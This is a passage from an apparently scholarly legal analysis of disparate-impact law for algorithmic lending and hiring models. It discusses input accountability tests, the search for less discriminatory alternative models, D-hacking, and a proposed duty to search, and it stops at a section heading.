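Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, proposed a stricter standard by writing the opinion of an imaginary supreme court. In the case, a police department in a city of animals uses a model to hire officers. Everyone agrees that the model's scores correlate with job performance, that species is not an input, that the model favours carnivores over herbivores, and that nobody can explain why it works. The lower courts rule for the department, partly because the herbivores cannot produce a better model. The supreme court reverses because the department should bear the consequences of not understanding its own model.

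The opinion's main argument concerns a model whose only input is the applicant's home address. Carnivores and herbivores live in different districts, so an applicant's address indicates their species. Carnivores also have better performance ratings on average, perhaps because of past discrimination. The address therefore predicts ratings, but only because it identifies carnivores. The department could not lawfully hire by species, and Grimmelmann and Westreich argue that it should not be able to infer species from addresses and hire on that basis. A correlation between a complicated model's scores and performance ratings cannot show whether the model is also just identifying carnivores.

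The department would have to show that its model does more than identify species. Ideally, it would also explain how the important inputs relate to the work. This is easy for running speed, since faster officers catch more suspects. It is harder for an applicant's favourite pop song, which the model also uses, but evidence that fast music makes officers exercise more would help. The imaginary court prefers a causal explanation but does not require one. It requires no justification from an employer whose model has no disparate impact.

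This proposal would change the law. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, observes that the correlation with performance would seem to satisfy the traditional test, and that explanation is not currently part of that test. The OCC's bulletin, which Grimmelmann and Westreich rely on, gives the proposal some support in lending.

Selbst and Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that machine learning is valuable partly because it finds relationships nobody would have guessed, so intuition is a poor guide to whether a model's reasons are acceptable. They would ask developers to explain how they built the model as well as how it works. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) takes the more radical view that discrimination law can hold companies accountable without any transparency.

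Intuition can also be too lenient. Long commutes plausibly make people quit, so an employer could explain the input that Evolv dropped, but the explanation would not reduce the racial disparity. Explanations are more useful for exposing inputs that only stand in for race than for deciding what to do about inputs that are both relevant and correlated with race.

### The input accountability test

Bartlett and colleagues offer a statistical test in place of an explanation. They derive it from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a challenge to Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The Supreme Court accepted that strength might be a legitimate requirement, but the state had no evidence relating height and weight to the strength the job needed, and it could have tested strength directly. Bartlett and colleagues infer that an input must predict a legitimate target without systematically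 penalising qualified members of a protected group. The Court did not need to go that far, because the state had not proved even a correlation.

Their input accountability test has four steps:

1. Choose a legitimate target, such as strength, and obtain records of it.
2. Use a regression to estimate how much of an input, such as height, the target accounts for:

$$\text{height}_i = \alpha \cdot \text{strength}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

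3. Check whether the residual $\varepsilon_i$, the part of person $i$'s height that strength does not account for, differs on average between the groups.
4. If it does, remove the input from the model.

Bartlett and colleagues demonstrate the test on 800 simulated prison guards, 256 of them women. The job requires a strength of 60, and the prison wants to hire only people at least 5 feet 10 inches tall. Among 1,200 simulated applicants, 93% of the women and 61% of the men are too short. The women are also weaker on average, so this difference alone proves little. But after accounting for strength, female guards are still about 35 percentage points less likely than male guards to reach the height cut-off, so height fails the test. A measurement of muscle mass passes, with a difference of about one point that chance could explain. It would still exclude more women than men, but only because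 fewer of the women are strong enough.

The test is easy to misapply. In a smaller illustration with six men and six women, four of the men and two of the women are strong enough for the job. The muscle exam fails one strong man and one strong woman, and Bartlett and colleagues call it unbiased. Yet it fails a quarter of the strong men and half of the strong women. Twelve people are too few to prove bias, but an auditor should compare error rates instead of counting errors.

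A more serious problem arises if the auditor uses loan repayment as the target, because repayment depends partly on luck. Suppose one input is each applicant's exact chance of repaying. In group A, that chance is 95% for half the applicants and 85% for the other half. In group B, it is 85% for half and 75% for the other half.

| | Average value of the input, group A | Average value of the input, group B |
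|---|---|---|
| People who repay | 90% | 80% |
| People who default | 88% | 79% |

Among people with the same outcome, group B has lower values, so the input fails the test even though it is exactly accurate for everyone. Bartlett and colleagues recognise that default is an imperfect measure of creditworthiness and suggest repeating the test with other measures, such as cash flow. They worry mainly about measurement errors that differ between groups. In this example, luck affects both groups equally, and the test still wrongly flags the input.

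An auditor can guard against this by also checking whether the input is calibrated, as it is in this example. That check is too lenient on its own, because a lender could pass it while redlining, which means refusing loans to everyone in a minority neighbourhood. Black and white residents of the neighbourhood might repay at the same average rate even if many of the Black applicants the lender refused were much safer than that average.

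### The cost in accuracy

Companies will object that these standards bar useful predictors, since almost everything about a person correlates with race or sex to some extent. Bartlett and colleagues reply that their test removes an input only if its correlation with race or sex goes beyond what the target explains, and that discrimination law has long accepted some loss of accuracy.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, measured the loss on about 307,000 consumer loans from a lender in Eastern Europe. They began with financial fundamentals, such as income, debts and credit scores, and added information about occupation, purchases, housing and family life. They then tested the 37 additional variables for bias against women and removed 3. One of these was whether the applicant had a marriage other than a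 civil one. Having such a marriage predicted fewer defaults, but after accounting for the fundamentals, women were about 7 percentage points less likely to have one, so rewarding it penalised them.

The researchers measured accuracy by the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. This probability was 0.7217 with the fundamentals alone and 0.7434 with everything added. Removing the three variables reduced it to 0.7409, so the lender would keep 88% of the improvement from the extra information.

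This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one lender and covers only bias by sex. Bartlett and colleagues also treated the credit scores as legitimate fundamentals and did not apply the test to them, although credit scores may be the input that most needs testing in the United States.

The researchers also ignored trivial differences, keeping an input if a random woman had a 49% to 51% chance of doing worse on its residual than a random man. As with the inputs defence that HUD abandoned, small differences that pass one at a time can add up, so the auditor should also test the final score. A failure is a good reason to demand an explanation, but removing every input that fails would be too strict because some can fail by chance.

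### Evidence the auditor can require

An auditor can ask for evidence on each part of the company's argument and decide beforehand what would defeat it.

| Point to establish | Evidence to request | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is legitimate | Design documents stating what the company wanted to predict and why | A lending model that also predicts who will accept a high price |
| The target captures the aim | A comparison with a second measure of the same aim, for each group | Groups with equal scores differ on the second measure, as patients did on illness |
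| The records are sound | The rules staff followed in recording outcomes, and outcomes for some people the model would reject | Staff used their discretion, and nobody compared the results by group |
| The model predicts the target | Its accuracy on later applicants, for each group, and its improvement over a simpler model | The company can show only a statistically significant correlation |
| The inputs are relevant | Evidence for how the most influential inputs relate to the aim, and input accountability tests of the inputs and the score | An influential input fails the test, and the company cannot explain why it belongs |
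| The cut-off is necessary | A calculation of the lowest acceptable score | The company rejects people who meet its own minimum |

The company has the burden of persuasion at this step, so missing evidence counts against it. A company that supplies all the evidence has justified its model, but the model can still fail the test if a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose.

Many companies will say that their vendor's trade secrets prevent them from answering an auditor's questions. Grimmelmann and Westreich's imaginary court would not force the police department to publish its model, but a department that kept the model secret could not use the model's accuracy as a defence. An auditor can apply the same rule. The vendor may show the auditor its evidence in confidence, but if it refuses, the auditor should disregard the accuracy figures in its sales brochure.

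## Defining and finding a less discriminatory model

The natural way to identify a less discriminatory alternative is to check on existing records that a proposed model is at least as accurate as the baseline and has a smaller disparity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that this check is not enough, because a worthless rule can pass it.

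### Why test results cannot define an alternative

The argument uses two sets of records. One predates the lender's model and shows which past borrowers repaid. The other lists everyone who has applied since the model's launch. As long as no two applicants are identical, a challenger could write a rule that approves everyone in the new records and exactly those in the old records who repaid. The rule makes no mistakes on the old records and has equal selection rates on the new ones, but it is useless for deciding on the next applicant.

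No judge would accept that rule, but it differs only in degree from models that people use. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts that each applicant will behave like the most similar past borrower, is also perfectly accurate on the records its developers built it from, and so is a large enough neural network. Developers call this overfitting, and they detect it by holding back some records and testing the model on those. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such records, because a challenger who has seen all the data can fit a proposed model to it.

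They therefore define an alternative by its expected performance. A model qualifies if a court can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the baseline and have a significantly smaller disparity in selection rates. If the two models are of the same type, such as decision trees of the same depth, better results on representative data are good grounds for that projection. If the challenger offers a complicated neural network in place of a simple formula, the same results deserve less trust, because a more flexible model can more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

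This definition is sound, but two auditors could easily disagree about how to apply "reasonably." An auditor can reduce the disagreement by creating the missing held-back records. This means setting aside a random part of the lender's data before anyone starts looking for alternatives, and using it only to test the final candidate. New applicants can serve the same purpose. Their approvals would reveal a disparity within months, though it could take years to learn whether they repay.

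### Data from before and after the launch

A lender can measure disparity after the launch because it needs only its decisions and each applicant's group. It can measure accuracy much less reliably, since it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Using data from after the launch may also be unfair to the lender. A lender might develop two equally accurate models, each with a disparity of 15 percentage points, and choose one arbitrarily. A year of real applications might then show a disparity of 15 points for the chosen model and 9 for the discarded one. A challenger who may use the new data could present the discarded model as an alternative, although the lender had no way of knowing that it was better.

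Laufer and colleagues conclude that the data a court should use depend on its purpose. The court should use only what the firm could have known if it wants to judge whether the firm developed its model responsibly, or to encourage firms to search for less discriminatory models before they launch. If it wants to improve future decisions, it should use all the available data. They do not resolve the conflict between these purposes.

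An audit is mainly about future decisions, so the auditor should use all the data to choose a replacement and state separately what the lender could have known when the model launched. Title VII reduces the conflict for employers because it requires a refusal to adopt the better model, and an employer that switches promptly when new data reveal one has not refused. HUD's 2013 rule does not require a refusal, so the conflict is sharper in housing.

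### How much disparity accuracy requires

Lenders sometimes argue that if one group repays more often than another, an accurate model must approve it more often. This is true of a perfect model. In the invented lender's population, 90% of group A and 80% of group B would repay, so approving exactly those people would produce a 10-point gap in approval rates. Laufer and colleagues worked out how accurate a model must be before this argument applies.

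They measure a model's usefulness to the lender, which they call utility, as

$$U = \text{TPR} - \lambda\,\text{FPR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the lender's approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its approval rate among people who would default. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily false positives count. With $\lambda = 1$, a perfect model scores 1 and a lottery scores 0. The invented lender's baseline approves 5,000 of the 8,600 people who would repay and 400 of the 1,400 who would default, so it scores 0.581 − 0.286, or about 0.296.

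Their theorem gives a threshold:

$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_A}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda\, n_B}{n_-}\right)(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the groups' repayment rates, where group A's rate is higher. A decision rule with no disparity and at least the baseline's utility exists exactly when the baseline's utility is at or below $U^*$.

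The proof starts from the perfect model and removes its 10-point gap with the smallest possible loss of utility. The lender could reject 600 people in group A who would repay, which lowers the true positive rate by 600/8,600, or 0.070. It could instead approve 400 people in group B who would default, which raises the false positive rate by 400/1,400, or 0.286. Rejecting the 600 reduces utility less, so the threshold is 1 − 0.070 = 0.930. The baseline's utility of 0.296 is far below it. Even a lender with a utility of 0.965 could halve the perfect model's gap by rejecting 300 people instead of 600.

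The theorem refutes the claim that different repayment rates make a disparity unavoidable, but it does not show that the lender could build a fairer model. It covers every possible way of dividing these 10,000 people into approved and rejected, including divisions that require knowing who will repay. A usable model has to treat people with the same inputs alike. If 100 applicants have identical files and 80 of them would repay, one of the divisions approves exactly those 80, but a usable model must approve all 100, reject all 100, or choose among them by lottery. An auditor therefore has to produce a fairer model to show that one exists.

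### How hard the search is

A firm might object that searching for the best alternative would take too long. Laufer and colleagues found some support for this. A decision rule specifies which types of applicant to approve, and each type affects both the lender's utility and the gap between the groups. With 30 types, there are more than a billion combinations. They proved that deciding whether any combination has a smaller disparity than the baseline without losing utility is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. The proof shows that a well-known hard problem, finding numbers in a list that add up to zero, can be encoded as a population of applicants.

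They also describe an efficient way to find a close approximation, provided the firm knows each type's chance of repaying. A close approximation is enough if the law ignores trivial improvements. In tests on 250 small simulated problems, approximate methods usually found an alternative where one existed. They stayed fast as the numbers describing the population grew longer, while the exact method slowed sharply.

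A lender of ordinary size can solve even the exact problem. With 6,000 applicants in group A and 4,000 in group B, every possible gap is a multiple of 1/12,000, so there are only 24,001 possible gaps between −100% and 100%. A program can go through the types one by one, recording the highest utility achievable at each gap. If every applicant were a separate type, this would take about 240 million steps, which a laptop can finish in seconds. The problem becomes hard only with far larger populations or far more precise figures.

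But a real lender does not know each type's chance of repaying. It has to estimate those chances from a sample, and a rule that is ideal for the sample may work poorly for the next applicants. A lack of data is therefore a better excuse than a lack of computing power for failing to find a less discriminatory model.

### Retraining the same model

The simplest search uses the randomness in training. Developers can retrain a model with a different seed, the random number that many training methods start from, or on a different random sample of their records. Laufer and colleagues tested both on the Adult dataset, which contains 1994 census records for 32,561 Americans. Their models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the protected groups were men and women. For each search they trained 10,000 models and repeatedly drew 100 of them. From each draw they picked the model with the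 smallest disparity on one set of held-back records, then measured its disparity on another set.

| Model and method | Change in disparity | Change in utility | How often the chosen model was also the best on the final records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
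| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |

The changes are relative to the average of the models drawn. The chosen random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was less disparate and slightly more useful. But the reductions in disparity are small, and the logistic regression lost some utility. On a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, no method reduced disparity significantly, and the search picked the best model about 1% of the time, the same as choosing at random from 100 models.

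The last column shows that even in the successful random-forest searches, the firm usually passed over a model that turned out to be less discriminatory. If a court treated every rejected model as evidence of wrongdoing, firms would have a reason not to search. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for having considered such models.

Critics of a duty to search object that it has no natural end. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. The firm first decides how large a reduction in disparity would justify the cost of training another model. If a training run costs $100 and a reduction of one percentage point is worth $1,000, the firm should stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.1 points. To find out when that happens, it needs to know how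 likely the next model is to beat the best so far. After $t$ models, that probability is at most

$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

where $\delta$ is the risk of error the firm accepts. The bound remains valid even if the firm keeps checking it and stops as soon as it likes the answer.

With $\delta$ = 5% and 60 models, the probability is at most 11%. If the smallest gap so far is 8 points, the expected reduction from the next model is at most 11% of that, or 0.9 points. This limit is very cautious, because it allows for any better model having no gap at all. The firm would need about 770 models to bring the limit below 0.1 points, or about 350 if it could assume that better models are rarer than worse ones. In practice, returns diminish much sooner. On credit, income and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models each new one reduced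 the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases this happened after fewer than ten.

An auditor can use this method to judge whether a lender searched for long enough. However, the lender chooses the dollar value of a smaller gap and could justify stopping at once by choosing a low one, so the auditor should set that value instead. The certificate also covers only one training procedure. If every version of a model relies on the same flawed input, retraining will not remove the flaw.

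### Changing the inputs and settings

A wider search changes how the developers build the model. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues suggest trying different sets of inputs, ways of filling in missing data and training settings. Developers already do this to improve accuracy, so the main extra step is calculating each version's disparity. They can also try another type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that a linear formula and a random forest may be about equally accurate but reach their predictions in different ways.

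Developers searching for a less discriminatory model can use knowledge of why a disparity arises. For instance, lenders that compare applicants' gross income put older people at a disadvantage, because more of older people's income is tax-free and they keep a larger share of it. Giving tax-free income more weight reduces the disparity and also measures ability to repay more accurately. Random retraining would be unlikely to find this improvement. Developers can also remove inputs, but they may have to remove related ones together.

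The size of the reduction in disparity is hard to predict. Black, Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot know in advance which changes will help most, and that there is little error to redistribute when the baseline model is already accurate. They expect larger reductions to be possible in lending, housing and hiring, where models often have both high error rates and large disparities.

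### Adding disparity to the training goal

Developers can also make a smaller disparity part of what the model learns. Training normally minimises a measure of prediction error, called the loss. The developers add a penalty for the gap between groups:

$$\text{loss} + \kappa \times |\text{gap}|$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how heavily training penalises a disparity. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.300 and a gap of 0.15, and another has a loss of 0.305 and a gap of 0.08. If $\kappa$ is 0.05, the totals are 0.3075 and 0.3090, so training favours the first model. If $\kappa$ is 0.10, they are 0.315 and 0.313, so training favours the second. By trying many values of $\kappa$, developers can estimate how much accuracy they would lose for each reduction in disparity.

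This is much more direct than retraining at random. But training software handles yes-or-no decisions such as approval badly, so developers usually replace the gap with a smoother approximation, and a model can do well on the approximation but poorly on the actual gap. Training also uses each applicant's group, which may expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

### An exact search for linear models

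Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, avoid the approximation. They search among linear models, which give each input a weight, add up the results and approve anyone whose total is high enough. For each person in the auditor's data, their program has a variable that equals 1 if the model makes a mistake about that person and 0 if it does not. Software for this kind of problem, called an integer program, then looks for the weights that minimise the disparity subject to two limits:

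$$\text{FNR} \le \text{FNR}_0 + \varepsilon_1 \qquad \text{FPR} \le \text{FPR}_0 + \varepsilon_2$$

Among people who would repay, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share the lender rejects. The subscript 0 marks the baseline's rates, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are allowances, normally zero. Limiting both error rates is stricter than requiring equal accuracy because it also rules out a model that makes as many mistakes as the baseline but replaces harmless ones with expensive ones.

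Unlike a random search, this method can prove that no linear model would have a much lower disparity than the baseline on the same records. The software reports the best model it has found and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model. If that bound is close to the baseline's disparity, the lender has this proof. The proof does not cover non-linear models, new inputs or different applicants.

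Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits across three datasets, two types of baseline model and three situations, including one in which the lender had tightened its standards. In two datasets, they compared men with women. In the third, from the credit-scoring company FICO, they compared people with short and long credit histories, which are not protected groups but often overlap with them. They measured disparity as the difference in false negative rates between the groups. On the records they searched, they found a less discriminatory model in all 18 audits, and in 14 the software proved that no linear model could do better within the limits.

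They then tested the models on fresh records. The disparity was still smaller than the baseline's in 15 of the 18 audits, and they take this as a sign that simple models generalise well. The models met the business limits much less often, as at least one of the two error rates was higher than the baseline's in 16 audits. Only two alternatives, both for the income dataset, had a smaller disparity without a rise in either error rate. The table shows the audits of logistic regression models in the standard situation.

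| Dataset | Disparity on the searched records | Disparity on fresh records | False positive rate on fresh records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German borrowers | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The FICO result is impressive because the alternative removed more than three-quarters of the disparity while raising each error rate by about one percentage point. The German alternative would cause a lender heavy losses, because it would approve 62% of the people who default. The search used 56 inputs but only about 200 German borrowers, so it could fit those borrowers almost perfectly and learn little about anyone else. An auditor who tested the model only on the records used in the search would have reported no disparity and a lower false positive rate than the baseline's.

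All these methods are easiest for the company that built the model. An outsider would usually need the trained model or a large part of its training data, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025).

### Gains that vanish in use

Searching through many models makes this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 15 points, and each is tested on a different random sample of 2,500 applicants. Chance typically moves each measurement by about 2 points, so the lowest measured gap will be around 10 points. The lender could announce that it had cut the disparity by a third, but the chosen model's true gap would still be 15 points.

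Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, or D-hacking. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers analyse data in many ways and publish whichever analysis reaches statistical significance. A firm can D-hack deliberately or by accident. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on Boston mortgage records, using software designed to reduce the gap between men and women. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the records into training and test data. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20%, compared with 9 to 11% for the others. But in one of the ten divisions its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A lender could have made logistic regression look like the least discriminatory type by reporting only that division.

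A model's gap can also grow when its applicants change. When Black, Gillis and Hall trained models on applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them on a more rural area nearby, the logistic regression's gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.0%, but its gap rose to 5.9% in the rural area, where another model had a gap of 2.7%. In a similar test, all four models had larger gaps in Tennessee than in California, where the researchers had trained them.

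These two causes need different safeguards. To account for chance, developers should repeat the test on many divisions of the data and report the average with a margin of error, as they already do for accuracy. They should choose a model using one set of records and report its disparity on another. Black, Gillis and Hall also want firms to register their testing plan in advance and keep a record of every analysis, so that an auditor can see whether a result is the only one obtained or the best of 500.

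None of this helps if future applicants differ from past ones, because every division of the old data contains only past applicants. To test for that, the developers need records from other regions or later periods. A regulator could also test models on a hidden set of hypothetical applicants, much as bank supervisors test whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession. The regulator would have to replace the set regularly, because developers who receive enough scores on it can gradually fit their models to it without ever seeing it.

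Courts require challengers to show that a disparity is too large to attribute to chance. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that firms should meet a similar standard when they claim their models are fair. This is reasonable, and the standard should apply equally to challengers who propose an alternative model, since they have just as much reason to report their luckiest result.

### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

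The invented lender's alternative model cuts the gap in approvals from 15 points to 8. It is as good as the baseline on some measures but not on others. In the last two rows of the table, one unit of profit is what the lender earns from one repaid loan.

| Measure | Baseline | Alternative | As good as the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.0% | 60.4% | Yes |
| Utility with $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.296 | 0.288 | No |
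| False negative rate | 41.9% | 41.2% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 28.6% | 30.0% | No |
| Profit if a default costs 2 units | 4,200 | 4,220 | Yes |
| Profit if a default costs 4 units | 3,400 | 3,380 | No |

Utility with $\lambda = 1$ assumes that a default costs the lender about six times as much as a repaid loan earns. This is because it weights the two error rates equally, although one extra default raises the false positive rate by 1/1,400 and one extra repaid loan raises the true positive rate by only 1/8,600. If the lender's real ratio is two, an auditor using this measure would reject an alternative that earns the lender more money. The alternative would also fail the limits that Gillis and colleagues place on both error rates, unless the auditor allowed the false positive rate to rise by 1.5 points. Those limits are useful when nobody knows the lender's costs, because a model that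 meets them is at least as profitable at any ratio. When the auditor knows the costs, profit is the better measure, provided that profit from repayment is the aim the lender defended at the second step.

If a default costs four units, the alternative loses 0.6% of the profit. Requiring exactly equal performance would be unrealistic, because with 10,000 applicants, chance alone could move the baseline's utility of 0.296 by about 0.026 in either direction, more than three times the difference between the two models. Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore count two models as equivalent if their performance is within a threshold that suits the context. They also read the case law, which is not entirely consistent, as allowing an alternative to be slightly less effective and to cost the defendant something. How close the performance must be remains unsettled, and the lender Upstart and the independent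 monitor of its lending model disagreed about it.

An auditor should fix a tolerable loss before the search, such as 1% of profit, and require evidence that the real loss is smaller. Accepting any loss within the margin of error would be too lenient when the sample is small, since with 100 applicants the margin is so wide that almost any model would qualify. The lender's past decisions can help set the figure. If the lender once rejected a model that was 2% more profitable, because the data were expensive or the model was hard to explain, it can hardly argue that a loss of 0.6% would defeat its purpose.

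The auditor should also report how much utility the lender would give up for each point by which the alternative narrows the gap. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is about 0.001 per point. A perfect model would have to give up 0.007 per point, by the arithmetic behind the theorem of Laufer and colleagues. The invented lender can reduce its disparity with less loss of utility because its baseline makes so many mistakes.

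### Which disparity should fall

Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, think that the search for alternatives focuses too much on approval rates. They imagine a lender with no credit histories for many applicants from one group. It approves those applicants by tossing a coin, weighted so that both groups have the same approval rate. Despite this parity, creditworthy people in one group depend on luck, while those in the other are judged on their records. Credit scores can create a similar problem because they contain more random error for minority applicants, who tend to have shorter or thinner credit histories.

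Caro and Nelson would therefore let a lender maximise its profit subject to a limit:

$$\alpha N + \beta I \le K + \gamma P$$

$N$ is the gap in approval rates. $I$ is differential inaccuracy, the difference between the groups' true positive rates plus the difference between their true negative rates. A true negative rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender rejects. $P$ is performance, the overall true positive rate plus the overall true negative rate. A regulator would choose the weights and the constant $K$, which it could set so that lenders already complying with the law would pass. A lender could then have a larger gap in approvals if its model's accuracy differed less between the groups or was higher overall.

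The two kinds of disparity conflict whenever groups repay at different rates. If a model has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, the gap in approvals is

$$(r_A - r_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

This is zero only if the groups repay equally often or the model is no better than chance. For the invented lender, it is 0.1 × 0.296, or about 3 points. The lender could in principle equalise its error rates and still cut the gap from 15 points to 3, so the conflict explains only a small part of its disparity.

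The coin example also shows a flaw in the formula. The table compares three policies. The figures for the alternative assume that it approves 3,240 of the 5,400 people in group A who would repay, and 1,820 of the 3,200 in group B. In the last row, the lender keeps its decisions about group A but approves 60% of group B by lottery.

| Policy | Gap in approvals ($N$) | Differential inaccuracy ($I$) | Performance ($P$) |
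|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.30 |
| Alternative | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| Lottery for group B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.09 |

The lottery has less disparity than the baseline on both measures, although it is exactly what Caro and Nelson wanted to prevent. The baseline rejects so many people in group B that its error rates for the two groups differ greatly, and the lottery happens to bring those rates closer together. If all three weights were 1 and $K$ were set so that the baseline just passed, the lottery would pass as well. No sensible lender would adopt the lottery, since at four units per default the lender's profit would fall by almost a third, but a measure of unfairness should not rely on the lender's pursuit of profit to rule it out. An auditor can catch the problem by calculating the true positive rate minus the false positive rate within each group. For group B, the lottery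 reduces this difference from 0.33 to zero.

Their proposal also depends on a regulator willing to choose the weights. They had the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in mind, and the Bureau has since removed the disparate impact test from its rules. A lender or an auditor who chose the weights without a regulator could make almost any model pass.

Under the legal test, the alternative at the third step must reduce the harm the challenger proved at the first, so the auditor should use the same measure at both steps. If the challenger proved a gap in approvals, an alternative that equalises only false negative rates, the measure Gillis and colleagues used in their audits, does not address that gap. The auditor should still report error rates for each group, because an alternative that approves more people from group B but selects them poorly will lead more of them to default.

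The auditor should calculate the chosen measure for every protected group, not just the one that complained, because a model that narrows the gap between Black and white applicants may widen the one between women and men. Gillis and colleagues' program can minimise the largest gap between any two groups, which keeps it from helping one group by harming another. However, when some groups are small, that largest gap is very sensitive to chance. If a group has only 40 applicants, the sealed records may contain too few of them to confirm any improvement, and the auditor should call the result for that group inconclusive.

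## Who must look for the alternative

In court, the challenger usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, although the defendant has the model, the data and the people who built it. Black and colleagues would move much of the work of finding one to the defendant. They argue that before a company uses a model to decide who gets a job, a home or credit, it should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models and adopt what it finds.

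### The argument for a duty to search

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many models are about equally accurate at the same task, and their disparities differ.
2. A developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to come upon the less discriminatory ones.
3. The developer can search for them cheaply.
4. A company that has not searched therefore cannot call its model "necessary".

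Simple counting supports the first premise. A model that is right about eight people out of ten can make its two mistakes in 45 different ways, some of which affect mainly women and others mainly men. With thousands of people, the number of ways is enormous. But there may be no usable model that makes a given set of mistakes. The retraining experiments of Laufer and colleagues showed that the models a developer can actually build may differ too little to matter, so a duty to search has to allow for honest searches that find nothing.

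The second premise is true of the best model but less true of a fairly good one. A developer who picks one of 100 equally accurate models without checking their disparities has a 1% chance of picking the least discriminatory model, but a 50% chance of picking one from the less discriminatory half. If the disparities are spread evenly from 10 to 15 points, a blind choice gives an average of 12.5 points. A developer who could measure the disparities exactly would get about 10.

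Whether the third premise holds depends on who is searching. Black and colleagues consider it practically trivial for developers to add a measure of disparity, since developers already compare many versions of a model. Some larger changes also need no new data. For example, a study of models for selecting tax returns to audit reduced a disparity by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was any fraud.

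Other changes, such as collecting new inputs, cost more. Black and colleagues would require a company to pay for any change that recovers its cost through better predictions, and for any that independent research has established as best practice. They would expect more effort where the disparity is larger, and would not accept the money already spent on launching the model as an excuse.

A landlord who buys a tenant score for 50 flats has no training data and cannot retrain the model, but can compare vendors or try another cut-off. The duty to search should therefore depend on what each party controls. The vendor should search among models, and the landlord among the settings the vendor leaves open. Both also need to know or estimate which groups applicants belong to, which adds cost and error outside mortgage lending.

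The argument is sound as a claim about proof. If nobody has compared a model with others, the company cannot show that the model is necessary, and it loses because it has the burden of persuasion at the second step. The failure to search does not make the model unnecessary, since it could still be the least discriminatory one available.

Under the proposal, a lender would have to show at the second step that its model serves a legitimate need and that it searched reasonably for a less discriminatory alternative, for instance with records of the input combinations it tried. The plaintiff could respond that the lender had skipped inexpensive and obvious options. A lender that had found a less discriminatory model and rejected it would have to prove that business necessity required the model it used instead. The third step would still cover alternatives the lender had overlooked.

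Laufer and colleagues warned that firms will avoid searching for alternatives if courts hold rejected models against them. A duty to search would counter this, because having no record of a search would also count against a firm.

### What courts have required of defendants

Title VII expressly requires the complaining party to demonstrate the alternative, but Black and colleagues argue that courts have often considered alternatives at the second step as well. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), soon after *Griggs*, the Fourth Circuit required an employer to show that there were "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" that would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. By 1974 three other appeals courts had followed. *Albemarle* then gave challengers their own chance to propose an alternative, but the Supreme Court did not expressly reject *Lorillard*. The Uniform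 Guidelines of 1978 included a reasonable search for alternatives in the employer's validation study. In 2006, long after Congress had amended Title VII, the Eighth Circuit held in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* that an employer's burden included showing that other measures "could not produce the same result".

In housing cases, the Second and Third Circuits required defendants to show that no less discriminatory alternative would serve, while other circuits put the burden on plaintiffs. HUD adopted the plaintiff's burden in its 2013 rule, reasoning that this "does not require either party to prove a negative". In December 1994 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the rules under ECOA, proposed that a credit score with a disparate impact would need both a business necessity and "no less discriminatory alternative available". The Board withdrew the proposal six months later after commenters objected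 to its standards of proof.

This history supports a duty to search but does not establish one. The text of the 1991 Act is a serious obstacle to the full *Lorillard* rule, because the challenger's step would be almost redundant if the employer had to prove that no alternative exists. A duty to make a reasonable search avoids that problem. It also answers HUD's concern, since a company that shows it trained and compared 60 models is proving something it did. HUD's regulation is still an obstacle, and Black and colleagues accept that HUD would probably have to amend it. HUD is unlikely to make that amendment, because it has proposed to delete the whole regulation.

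### Whether existing law is enough

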